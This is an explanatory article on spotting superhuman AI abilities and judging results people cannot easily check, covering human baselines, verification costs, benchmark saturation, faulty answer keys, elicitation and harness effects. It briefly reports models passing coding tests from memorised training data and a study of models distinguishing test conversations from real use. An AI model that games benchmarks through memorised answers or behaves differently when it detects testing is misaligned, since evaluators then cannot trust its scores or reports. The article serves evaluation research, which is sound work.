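# Detecting superhuman AI abilities early, and recognising results that humans cannot easily check

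## What superhuman ability is and why it can go unseen

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has a superhuman ability when it performs a task better than a stated human reference, such as the best individual expert with the same tools and the same amount of time. Public matches against champions made it clear when board game programs had reached that level, but most other abilities have no comparable contest. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text and can then write software, attempt proofs or suggest drug candidates. Its developers find out which of these things it does well largely by testing it, and no one tests every ability. A model can therefore overtake the best people at a task before anyone notices, and its later work at that task may be too hard for people to judge.

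### The human reference

The meaning of "superhuman" depends on which humans the AI is compared with. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists four readings: better than the average person at the task, better than the average expert, better than any individual, or better than humanity's collective effort. A team of specialists with software, a library and a few months to work falls between the last two, and comparing AI with such a team matters a good deal in practice.

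Atari video games show how much a claim of superhuman ability depends on which humans a program is compared with. Researchers who train programs to play these games usually report scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human baseline, the measured performance of a described group of people. A program called Rainbow had a median score of about 200% across the games, but the people used for the baseline were closer to beginners than to champions. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records on the same scale and found that their median was about 4,400%. Rainbow was therefore far above the baseline but far below the world records.

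*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would build a human baseline from a large sample representing adults with at least an upper secondary education. It would give them the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, then report the percentage of the sample that the system beats. This works for questions about ordinary competence but much less well for questions about the best expert, because such a sample will probably contain no leading number theorist. The researchers also warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. They considered asking a system to match the top scorer, but noted that it is hard to put an error margin on a maximum. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) widens the comparison to the whole world population, including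 babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, and acknowledges that this may set a lower bar than a sample of healthy, educated people.

Tools also complicate the comparison between models and humans. A model's harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test, can change its score a great deal. Burnell and colleagues say that crediting the model itself for a gain from the harness is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, since that is what people will use, but then the humans in the baseline need tools too.

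A test result may also be a poor guide to the task the test represents. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did as well as people or better on the bar exam, but *Evaluating AI Evaluation* cautions that this does not make it able to practise law. People who do well on the exam tend to have the other skills a lawyer needs, but this may not be true of a model. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined the standard test sets (benchmarks) for language understanding and found no sound basis for claims that models had surpassed humans on them, or for claims that humans were still ahead. The systems of 2023 are long out of date, but the same reasoning applies to their successors. A bad comparison leaves both possibilities open, although people tend to remember only that it undermines the superhuman claim.

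### Uneven ability

AI ability is uneven, so a few well-chosen tests may miss the areas where it is superhuman. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the strengths of several recent systems on eight dimensions and found broadly the same profile in all of them. Their strongest dimensions included knowledge of facts and meanings, language and social cognition, while their weakest included planning actions, choosing means to an end, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a similar contrast. OpenAI's o3 had passed the expert baseline on graduate-level science questions by the end of 2024, scoring 87.7%, while people were still better than robots at household chores.

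Researchers call this pattern "jagged". For detection, the small-scale variation matters more than the broad pattern. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas of high error, with no visible border between them, so a model answers one prompt correctly and confidently fails on another that looks nearly the same. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. Users are usually warned about the areas of high error, but for anyone looking for superhuman ability, the problem is that the areas of high competence are easy to miss. An expert who has just seen a model fail at an easy task has learned very little about what it can do on a slightly different one.

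The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, offers a partial explanation of why pockets of superhuman ability lie where they do. Much current training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and an automatic check rewards the good ones. Wei argues that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the results, so he expects AI to be much smarter at verifiable tasks. In support, he observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that models have since solved them. His argument is plausible, but benchmarks are limited evidence for it. They become popular partly because they are easy to check, so they would barely show any progress models had made on tasks that are hard to check.

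### What it costs to check an answer

Verification asymmetry is the difference between the effort needed to produce an answer and the effort needed to check it. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers, another of Wei's examples, takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims take far more effort to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

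*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that when a question has exactly one right answer, checking is never harder than solving, because anyone who can solve the problem can compare their own solution with the given answer. Someone who can only check answers may have to find the right one by trying candidates one by one, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. When a question has many right answers, checking can be harder than solving, because producing one good answer does not help much in judging a different one. Claims that something is absent are even harder to check. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of a program, which may be fairly quick to write but can take a full audit or a formal proof to confirm free of security holes.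 Confirming a particular hole that someone has already pointed out is usually far easier.

Four kinds of output show the range. The first is the factors of a large number. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard, and RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on this difference. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition obtained the two factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit number that had stood as a public challenge for decades. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the work at about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth roughly $414,000 and spread over many processors for about two weeks. A reader can check the result by dividing RSA-260 by the published factor. IlSoftware.it's *RSA-260 fattorizzato dopo 35 anni* illustrates the principle with 77 = 7 × 11, which differs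 from the larger case only in the number of digits.

A long mathematical proof is harder to check. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that it may be infeasible to confirm that a 50-page proof is valid throughout, but it is often manageable to decide whether one disputed step follows from the step before. In such a dispute, they use the term "witness" for a short, checkable piece of evidence that an answer is wrong, such as a counterexample. A proof may still be wrong even if no one has found a witness against it.

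Checking a five-year forecast costs little, but it takes five years no matter how much anyone spends. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of the forecaster's accuracy, because a forecast that gave an event a 70% chance isn't proved right or wrong when the event happens. Checking a proposed drug target, a molecule in the body that a drug would act on to treat a disease, takes laboratory work and then trials in patients. A trial may also fail because of the particular drug rather than the target.

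| Output | Who or what can check it | Cost of the check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factors of a 260-digit number | Anyone with a computer, by one division | Next to nothing | None |
| A 50-page proof | Specialist readers, or a proof-checking program once someone has put the proof into its language | Modest for one disputed step; for the whole, possibly more than any reader can manage | Short for one step, open-ended for the whole |
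| A five-year forecast | The event itself | Little beyond keeping the record | Five years |
| A proposed drug target | Laboratories, then trials in patients | High | Years |

Preparation can move a task up this table. A competition problem is trivial to mark with the answer key, the stored answers against which a benchmark grades a model. But somebody had to write the key, and nobody has one for the outputs people most want from a superhuman system. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) likewise argues that in research done with AI agents, the tasks most worth delegating are the hardest to verify. It claims that even a 200-line script takes more focused effort to review than to write, because the reviewer first has to reconstruct the author's reasoning. It also predicts that most errors will get in through plausible work that a tired researcher accepts without checking carefully.

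### Existence, correctness and understanding

A remarkable result from an AI system raises three separate questions: whether the system has a superhuman ability, whether the result is correct, and whether anyone understands it. People tend to confuse these questions, but almost any combination of answers is possible.

In September 2026 Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used the company's model, Claude, to help factor RSA-896, a number with 896 binary digits that is slightly larger than RSA-260. *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*, in Rzeczpospolita, reports that the job took ten days on up to 2,048 graphics processors. Claude had helped to adapt an existing open-source program, CADO-NFS, to run on those processors, and Weis stressed that the underlying algorithm was not significantly faster. A human team had already used the same program to factor RSA-250 in 2020 (*New record set for cryptographic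 challenge*, 2020). The RSA-896 result broke a record, and people have fully verified it and understand it well. It is decent evidence of programming skill and a great deal of hardware, but hardly any evidence of superhuman ability at factoring. Working out which of these a result came from is the problem of attribution. Conversely, a model with a real ability can still get a given problem wrong.

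A result can also be correct before anyone understands it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people can safely use AI to find proofs or predict how proteins fold, because they can verify the answer without working out how the system reached it. It contrasts these cases with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. The argument seems right, but it covers only the search that led to a proof. Not understanding the proof itself matters much more to a mathematician who wants to build on the result. Both kinds of understanding are in question for the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* attributes to a mathematician working with Claude.

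### Missed abilities and false alarms

People watching for superhuman AI abilities can overlook a real one or announce one that doesn't exist. Both mistakes happened, to some extent, in a single episode in November 2026.

In late November rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects much of online banking. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* traces them to a blog comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on 24 November, then a post by an app developer on the 28th, to which Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. On 30 November Anthropic announced its actual result, which was a theoretical weakness in two newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers and did not affect RSA.

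Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, reports that Anthropic's stock price rose 15% amid the rumours, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency spent time examining what turned out to be a false alarm. About two dozen cryptographers had also formed a group to help with potential breaks in encryption. Their effort is harder to count as a loss from the false alarm, because they reviewed Anthropic's real result and news of the group had fed the speculation. People may also be less likely to heed the next warning.

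Oddly, a break of RSA is one of the easiest claims to verify. Publishing the factors of one suitable 2048-bit number would have settled the matter immediately. But easy verification only helps when somebody shows the answer, and a laboratory that could break RSA would have strong reasons to keep quiet. The absence of published factors therefore could not disprove the rumour, and only Anthropic's statement calmed it.

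The public also missed a small ability during the same days. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* reports that the weakness came from work earlier in November with an unreleased version of Claude. For some weeks, the public could only guess at a new cryptanalysis result that an internal model (one that a laboratory uses but has not released) had helped produce. The delay did no evident harm, because the attack would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The Straits Times notes that if the result had concerned RSA, attackers could have forged digital signatures and read protected traffic. Missing an ability risks that kind of damage and leaves everyone else less time to prepare. The developer knew about this ability, but when the developer misses one too, nobody has a reason to prepare.

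Missing fewer superhuman abilities usually means accepting more false alarms, and the right balance depends on the ability. Overlooking a talent for crosswords would do little harm, but codebreaking is serious enough that a few embarrassing false alarms seem acceptable.

### When people can no longer set the test

Marro and colleagues give a name to the point where the ordinary way of measuring models, with questions and an answer key, stops registering significant improvement at the frontier: the "post-comprehension regime". One or more of four conditions hold in it:

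1. People cannot reliably write questions hard enough for the best models.
2. People cannot supply the right answers, and cannot practically verify an answer that a model proposes as the reference.
3. People cannot judge whole solutions.
4. People cannot tell whether a question is truly difficult or merely ambiguous or badly posed, so labels of difficulty lose their meaning.

A field needs to meet only one of these conditions to enter the regime, so the regime is less unusual than its name suggests. Drug target discovery arguably met the second condition long before AI, since nobody could confirm a proposed target in time to grade a test with it. Factoring may never meet any of them. A person can multiply two large primes to create a problem that no existing machine can solve. However capable models become, that person will already know the answer and can check a model's answer with a single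 multiplication. It therefore makes more sense to ask which fields have entered the regime than whether AI as a whole has.

Marro and colleagues believe that mathematics is now moving beyond what people can judge, and they cite the speed at which models have mastered each new set of problems. In their own experiment, people with master's or doctoral degrees in mathematics or computer science could still settle the disputed claims. These judges could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. Since the researchers could not study superhuman models directly, they had weak models judge disputes between strong ones as a stand-in for outmatched humans. Under their remedy, critique-resilient benchmarking, people rule only on specific alleged errors. The researchers grant that software tools and machine-checked proofs also ease the four conditions,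 but do not think these remove them, because someone still has to understand what the tool does and check that it was given the intended problem.

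## Benchmarks with answer keys and where they stop measuring

An ordinary benchmark detects superhuman ability by comparing a model's score on a fixed set of questions with the human baseline on the same questions. A program marks the model's answers against an answer key. If the model beats the people by more than luck could explain, that is evidence of superhuman ability on questions of that kind.

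FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a single whole number. It gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. Nobody has to read the reasoning, so testing another model takes little human effort.

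A model can do no better on a single question than match the answer key, so the benchmark cannot show that the model is better than the person who wrote that answer. It can show that the model answers more questions correctly than any one person could, or answers them faster.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require the top models' scores to be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top scores cluster at a low level, they call it stagnation, because the scores of the next, better generation of models may spread out again. A benchmark can remain unsaturated after models pass the human baseline. If the best people score 60%, the questions can still separate a model at 70% from one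 at 85%.

A study of 60 language benchmarks found nearly half of them saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, and those curated by experts lasted longer. Keeping the questions private made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence for that finding is weak. The figure of nearly half is also uncertain, because it depends on how the study calculates sampling error. Its saturation index compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the sampling error, which it calculates as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of questions. This stops a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, but it also makes models look harder to tell apart. When the index used the real numbers, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

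Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, saturated in 14 months. In July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 6.3%, and most leading models scored zero (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). That October, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, in one run (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). While GPT-5.4 Pro was still the best performer, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that FrontierMath's makers expected saturation in the next year or two.

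Models reached near-perfect scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 within months of its correction. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the problems with a corrected set, including 43 in Tier 4. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on the blog of the company noze. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98%. Two of the 43 problems are public and normally don't count, so 97.6% matches 40 right answers out of 41. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists GPT-6.1 Sol first, with 100% in an Epoch AI run dated 29 September. Scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable, because it changed what a perfect solver could score.

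A saturated benchmark can no longer put an upper limit on what a model can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* cites Claude Opus 4.6, which solved over 80% of the tasks that the evaluation group METR uses to estimate time horizons (the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate). Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with an upper bound of 60 hours.

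Harder questions of the same type will not help for long. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says benchmarks usually consist of short, text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can still do better than models. It argues that benchmark makers now have to give up at least one of these features. Epoch AI's staff tried a task with pictures, in which they laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. Top models scored about 40%. This test is useful for finding where models lag behind people, but it cannot measure ability above human level. Measuring that requires problems nobody has solved, such as those in the benchmark introduced in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, which draws on the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

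### Errors in the answer key

If a share e of the answer key is wrong, a solver that answers every question correctly will be marked wrong on only those questions. The real ceiling is therefore about 1 − e, not 100%.

If a benchmark has 500 questions and its answer key is wrong on 40 of them (8%), a perfect solver scores 460, or 92%. A solver that is right 96% of the time scores about 88.3% (0.96 × 0.92), which is 3.7 percentage points lower, if its mistakes are independent of the key's. This estimate ignores the rare case in which the solver and the key give the same wrong answer.

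Both scores depend partly on which 500 questions the makers chose. The standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is 1.2 points for the perfect solver and 1.4 for the other. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a standard error of about 1.9 points for the difference. By the usual 95% standard, the difference has to exceed 1.96 times that, or about 3.7 points. Before rounding, it is slightly too small, so the benchmark narrowly fails to distinguish a perfect solver from one that gets one question in 25 wrong. With a flawless key, the scores would be 100% and 96%, and the same calculation would distinguish them easily. Comparing the solvers question by question would also work better, since the wrong keys take the same marks from both, but a table of overall scores does not allow that.

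The ceiling can also expose cheating. A solver that scores well above 92% on this benchmark must be reproducing some of the key's mistakes, probably because it saw the key in training.

Real answer keys can have error rates far above 8%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the June correction, after human review, addressed errors in 42%. Software benchmarks also contain faulty problems, although they use tests instead of a list of answers. SWE-bench gives a model faults reported in real open-source projects to fix, then runs tests that the model has not seen. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimated that 5–10% of these were still faulty. Two later OpenAI audits, *Why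 SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found far more faulty problems.

| Benchmark | Sample | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, all tiers | All 350 problems | An AI-assisted review, then people | 135 corrected and 12 removed, together 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, which o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | At least six engineers per problem, with a further team rechecking the flagged ones | 59.4% of the 138 flawed |
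| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 286 problems that an automatic filter had flagged, out of 731 | AI agents with a researcher's final judgement and, separately, five engineers per problem | 200 broken (27.4% of 731) by the first method, 249 (34.1%) by the second |

Correcting FrontierMath raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. That would be expected if the faults had lowered the highest possible score for every model. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If each of those 19 faults would have lost a perfect solver a point, the highest possible score was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was considerably better than it looked. But faults differ in their effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two repairs from January 2026. One fixed the grader, which had been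 rejecting correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The other fixed a badly stated problem, and only two of the models that retried it solved the corrected version.

The 59.4% fault rate for SWE-bench Verified applies only to problems that o3 struggled with, where faults are probably concentrated. That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500, so a solver that has never seen the tests could score at most roughly 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and was already close to that limit. In one faulty problem, the tests require a function called get_annotation, a name the task never mentions, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

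OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after its second audit. The best score on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, even though about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. If every fault made the tests reject good work, an honest solver could not score above about 70%. Some faults must therefore make the tests accept bad work, unless models are guessing the hidden requirements or remembering the code. There is evidence that some tests are too lenient and let incomplete fixes through. OpenAI's engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

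OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people trust because it sells coding models, but outsiders found similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post auditing 100 random problems, found that the most common fault was lenient tests. In one problem, the tests required an "is not one of" check to behave like "is one of", because the project's programmers had not yet noticed their bug. A commenter who audited the whole set judged 15–24% of it unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index.

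AI did much of the first screening for both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. This makes sense once models are about as good as the people who write the answer keys, because any disagreement between a model and the key is then worth checking. But such a review may miss mistakes that the models share with the key.

### Weak human baselines

Even with a perfect answer key, a claim of superhuman ability needs a sound human score for comparison, which many benchmarks lack. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

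FrontierMath has a human baseline, and Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* is unusually open about the baseline's defects. Around forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and formed eight teams, each with 4.5 hours for 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. The model o4-mini scored 22%, less than one problem ahead of the average team, so it was above or below human level depending on which human figure one uses.

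Both human figures are questionable. None of the eight teams had experts in all four of the advanced subjects, so the average is probably too low for a well-chosen team. In the combined figure, people get eight attempts at each problem and the model gets one. The teams also had little time. Epoch AI says elsewhere that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher several hours. The teams could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI.

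The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. Adjusting for this moves the human range to about 30–52%, but the same adjustment puts o4-mini at 37%, although it scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI's best guess for people, 30–50%, therefore relies more on judgement than on measurement.

The competition's 23 problems came from Tiers 1 to 3, so it gives no human score to compare with Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4. It also took place before the answer key was corrected, so even lower-tier scores are hard to compare with newer results. Astra's result still seems superhuman in breadth, since hardly any mathematician could work across so many fields. But for any single problem, the key is evidence that at least one person could find the answer.

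Better reporting would make such judgements easier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the human and AI tests, or to explain why there was no human test. Another forum post, *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, objects to the common practice of publishing a single "human performance" figure. Makers who want their benchmark to look hard can take that figure from above-average people, and readers cannot tell how many people a model outperforms.

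### Whether the score measures the named ability

Construct validity is how well a benchmark score supports claims about the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A high score is good evidence of that ability if the questions are new to the model, resemble the full range of the task, and cannot be answered by an easier method. Agreement with other tests of the same ability strengthens the evidence. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

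The most common easier route is memory. To look for it in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from only a problem's identification code. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled which release of the software had introduced an option that was required to pass the tests but was missing from the task description. Part of the score therefore measured what the models had seen in training.

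FrontierMath raises the same suspicion, because OpenAI paid for it and has the solutions to many of the problems. In the old Tier 4, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. The difference is not statistically significant, and leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern. That is reassuring, although a modest advantage could go undetected in samples this small. The evidence on hacking ability is less reassuring. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark of exploits, but noze reports that its score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of the fall may be because the new problems are harder.

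A model can also take a shortcut that the rules allow. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know of the preprint. FrontierMath allows models to look up papers, so the solution counted, but it is better evidence of skill at searching the literature than of mathematical reasoning. Either skill might be useful to a researcher, but they will help with different problems.

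The form of the answer also limits what a benchmark can measure. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from early 2025, notes that FrontierMath accepts only answers that are easy to check, such as an integer or a matrix, and argues that competitions with such answers require quite different skills from competitions that ask for proofs. OpenAI now says that Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems, so AI may now be able to do research mathematics, but FrontierMath scores alone could not have established this.

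Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to get round the faults of individual benchmarks by estimating abilities from many of them at once. Psychologists similarly look for a few hidden traits that would explain why people's scores on certain tests rise and fall together. Applied directly to language models, this method mostly measures model size, because bigger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns therefore treats size separately, in a statistical model where size influences the hidden abilities and the abilities influence the scores, with an allowance for error in each benchmark. On data from a public leaderboard, his model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size. This is a fair test of whether the estimates capture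 real abilities, because the predicted scores played no part in making them. Kearns's approach requires knowing each model's size, which the leading laboratories usually don't disclose.

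## Why a test score is only a lower bound

Even with a flawless answer key and a fair human baseline, a benchmark measures only how a model performs in the tester's setup. A model that solves a problem without remembering the answer has the ability to solve it, but a failure may mean either that the problem is too hard for the model or that the tester prompted it badly, withheld a useful tool or stopped it too soon. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do with questions of that kind. Elicitation is the effort to raise that bound by getting the model to show its full ability.

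### Elicitation step by step

Testers usually begin with the prompt, because it is the easiest thing to change. A model may misread what the tester wants or answer in a form that the grader rejects, and a clearer request can fix both. The best wording differs from model to model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones, and found that questions that drew out this skill in one model could leave another scoring close to chance. A tester who saw only the low score would not have known that the questions had caused it.

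A model that knows the right method but slips in long calculations may fail a plain test and succeed once it can run code. The harness can also make the model plan before it acts. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three harnesses on general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with its best harness than with its worst, excluding runs that a software fault had spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest harness also had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the gap. With the spoiled runs excluded, Opus gained more from the elaborate harnesses on these tasks than the two smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

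The computing budget limits how long a model can work on a problem. Testers often measure it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets that published tests typically allow with much larger ones. They ran six models on these five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
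|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely. Still, newer models generally kept improving on those problems after the two oldest had levelled off. Testing with a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate the newest models most, which makes new abilities harder to detect. On a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

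Further training changes the model itself. Training on a few worked examples may bring out an ability the model had learned but rarely used. It may also teach the model a new ability, so a higher score after training is harder to interpret.

Readers of a published score often cannot tell how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited whether evaluations disclose details such as tools and prompting strategy. It acknowledges that an evaluation can disclose all of these and still have used poor prompts.

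### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a given problem in one attempt. The chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, a test that allows only one attempt will nearly always record the problem as beyond the model. Over 300 attempts, the model has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of succeeding at least once.

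The formula also shows that a few failures prove little. A model that fails five times out of five could still have a success rate of 45%, since 0.55^5 is about 5%. To rule out a success rate of 1% with the same confidence, a tester needs about 300 consecutive failures.

A benchmark contains problems with different values of p, so *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) averages the formula over all of them. The variation in p makes a large difference in practice. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave a small model, Gemma-2B, a set of programming contest problems. It solved 0.02% of them with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000 attempts each. If the model had had the same 0.02% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, it would have solved about 86% of them with 10,000 attempts. Most of the problems must have been far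 harder for the model than the average suggests, and some were perhaps impossible.

More attempts are useful only if something can pick out a correct one. For software repairs, Brown and colleagues could use each project's own tests. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one. They had no comparable check for a set of mathematics word problems. After 10,000 attempts per problem, a small Llama model had answered 98.4% of them correctly at least once. But when the researchers chose the final answer by majority vote, or with another model that scored the candidates, they got only about 41% right, hardly more than with 100 attempts.

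An imperfect check also limits how much repeated attempts help. If 1% of attempts are right and the check wrongly passes 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the attempts it passes are wrong, however many the model makes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work in which such false passes capped the accuracy of repeated attempts at writing code.

In a benchmark, the answer key shows which attempts are correct, so repeated attempts can reveal an ability that nobody can use yet. Outside the benchmark, people need another way to recognise the right answer, and *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) lists software tests and proof checking among the options. A model that proves a theorem once in 300 attempts is useful to someone with a proof-checking program, but one that names a good drug target at the same rate is much less useful, because a laboratory would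 have to investigate all the other suggestions too.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same day and the same set of games.

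The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, a minimal interface used for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies and now publishes both scores.

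Memory mattered much more than reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at all six settings, including "none", but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run that scored 62.7%.

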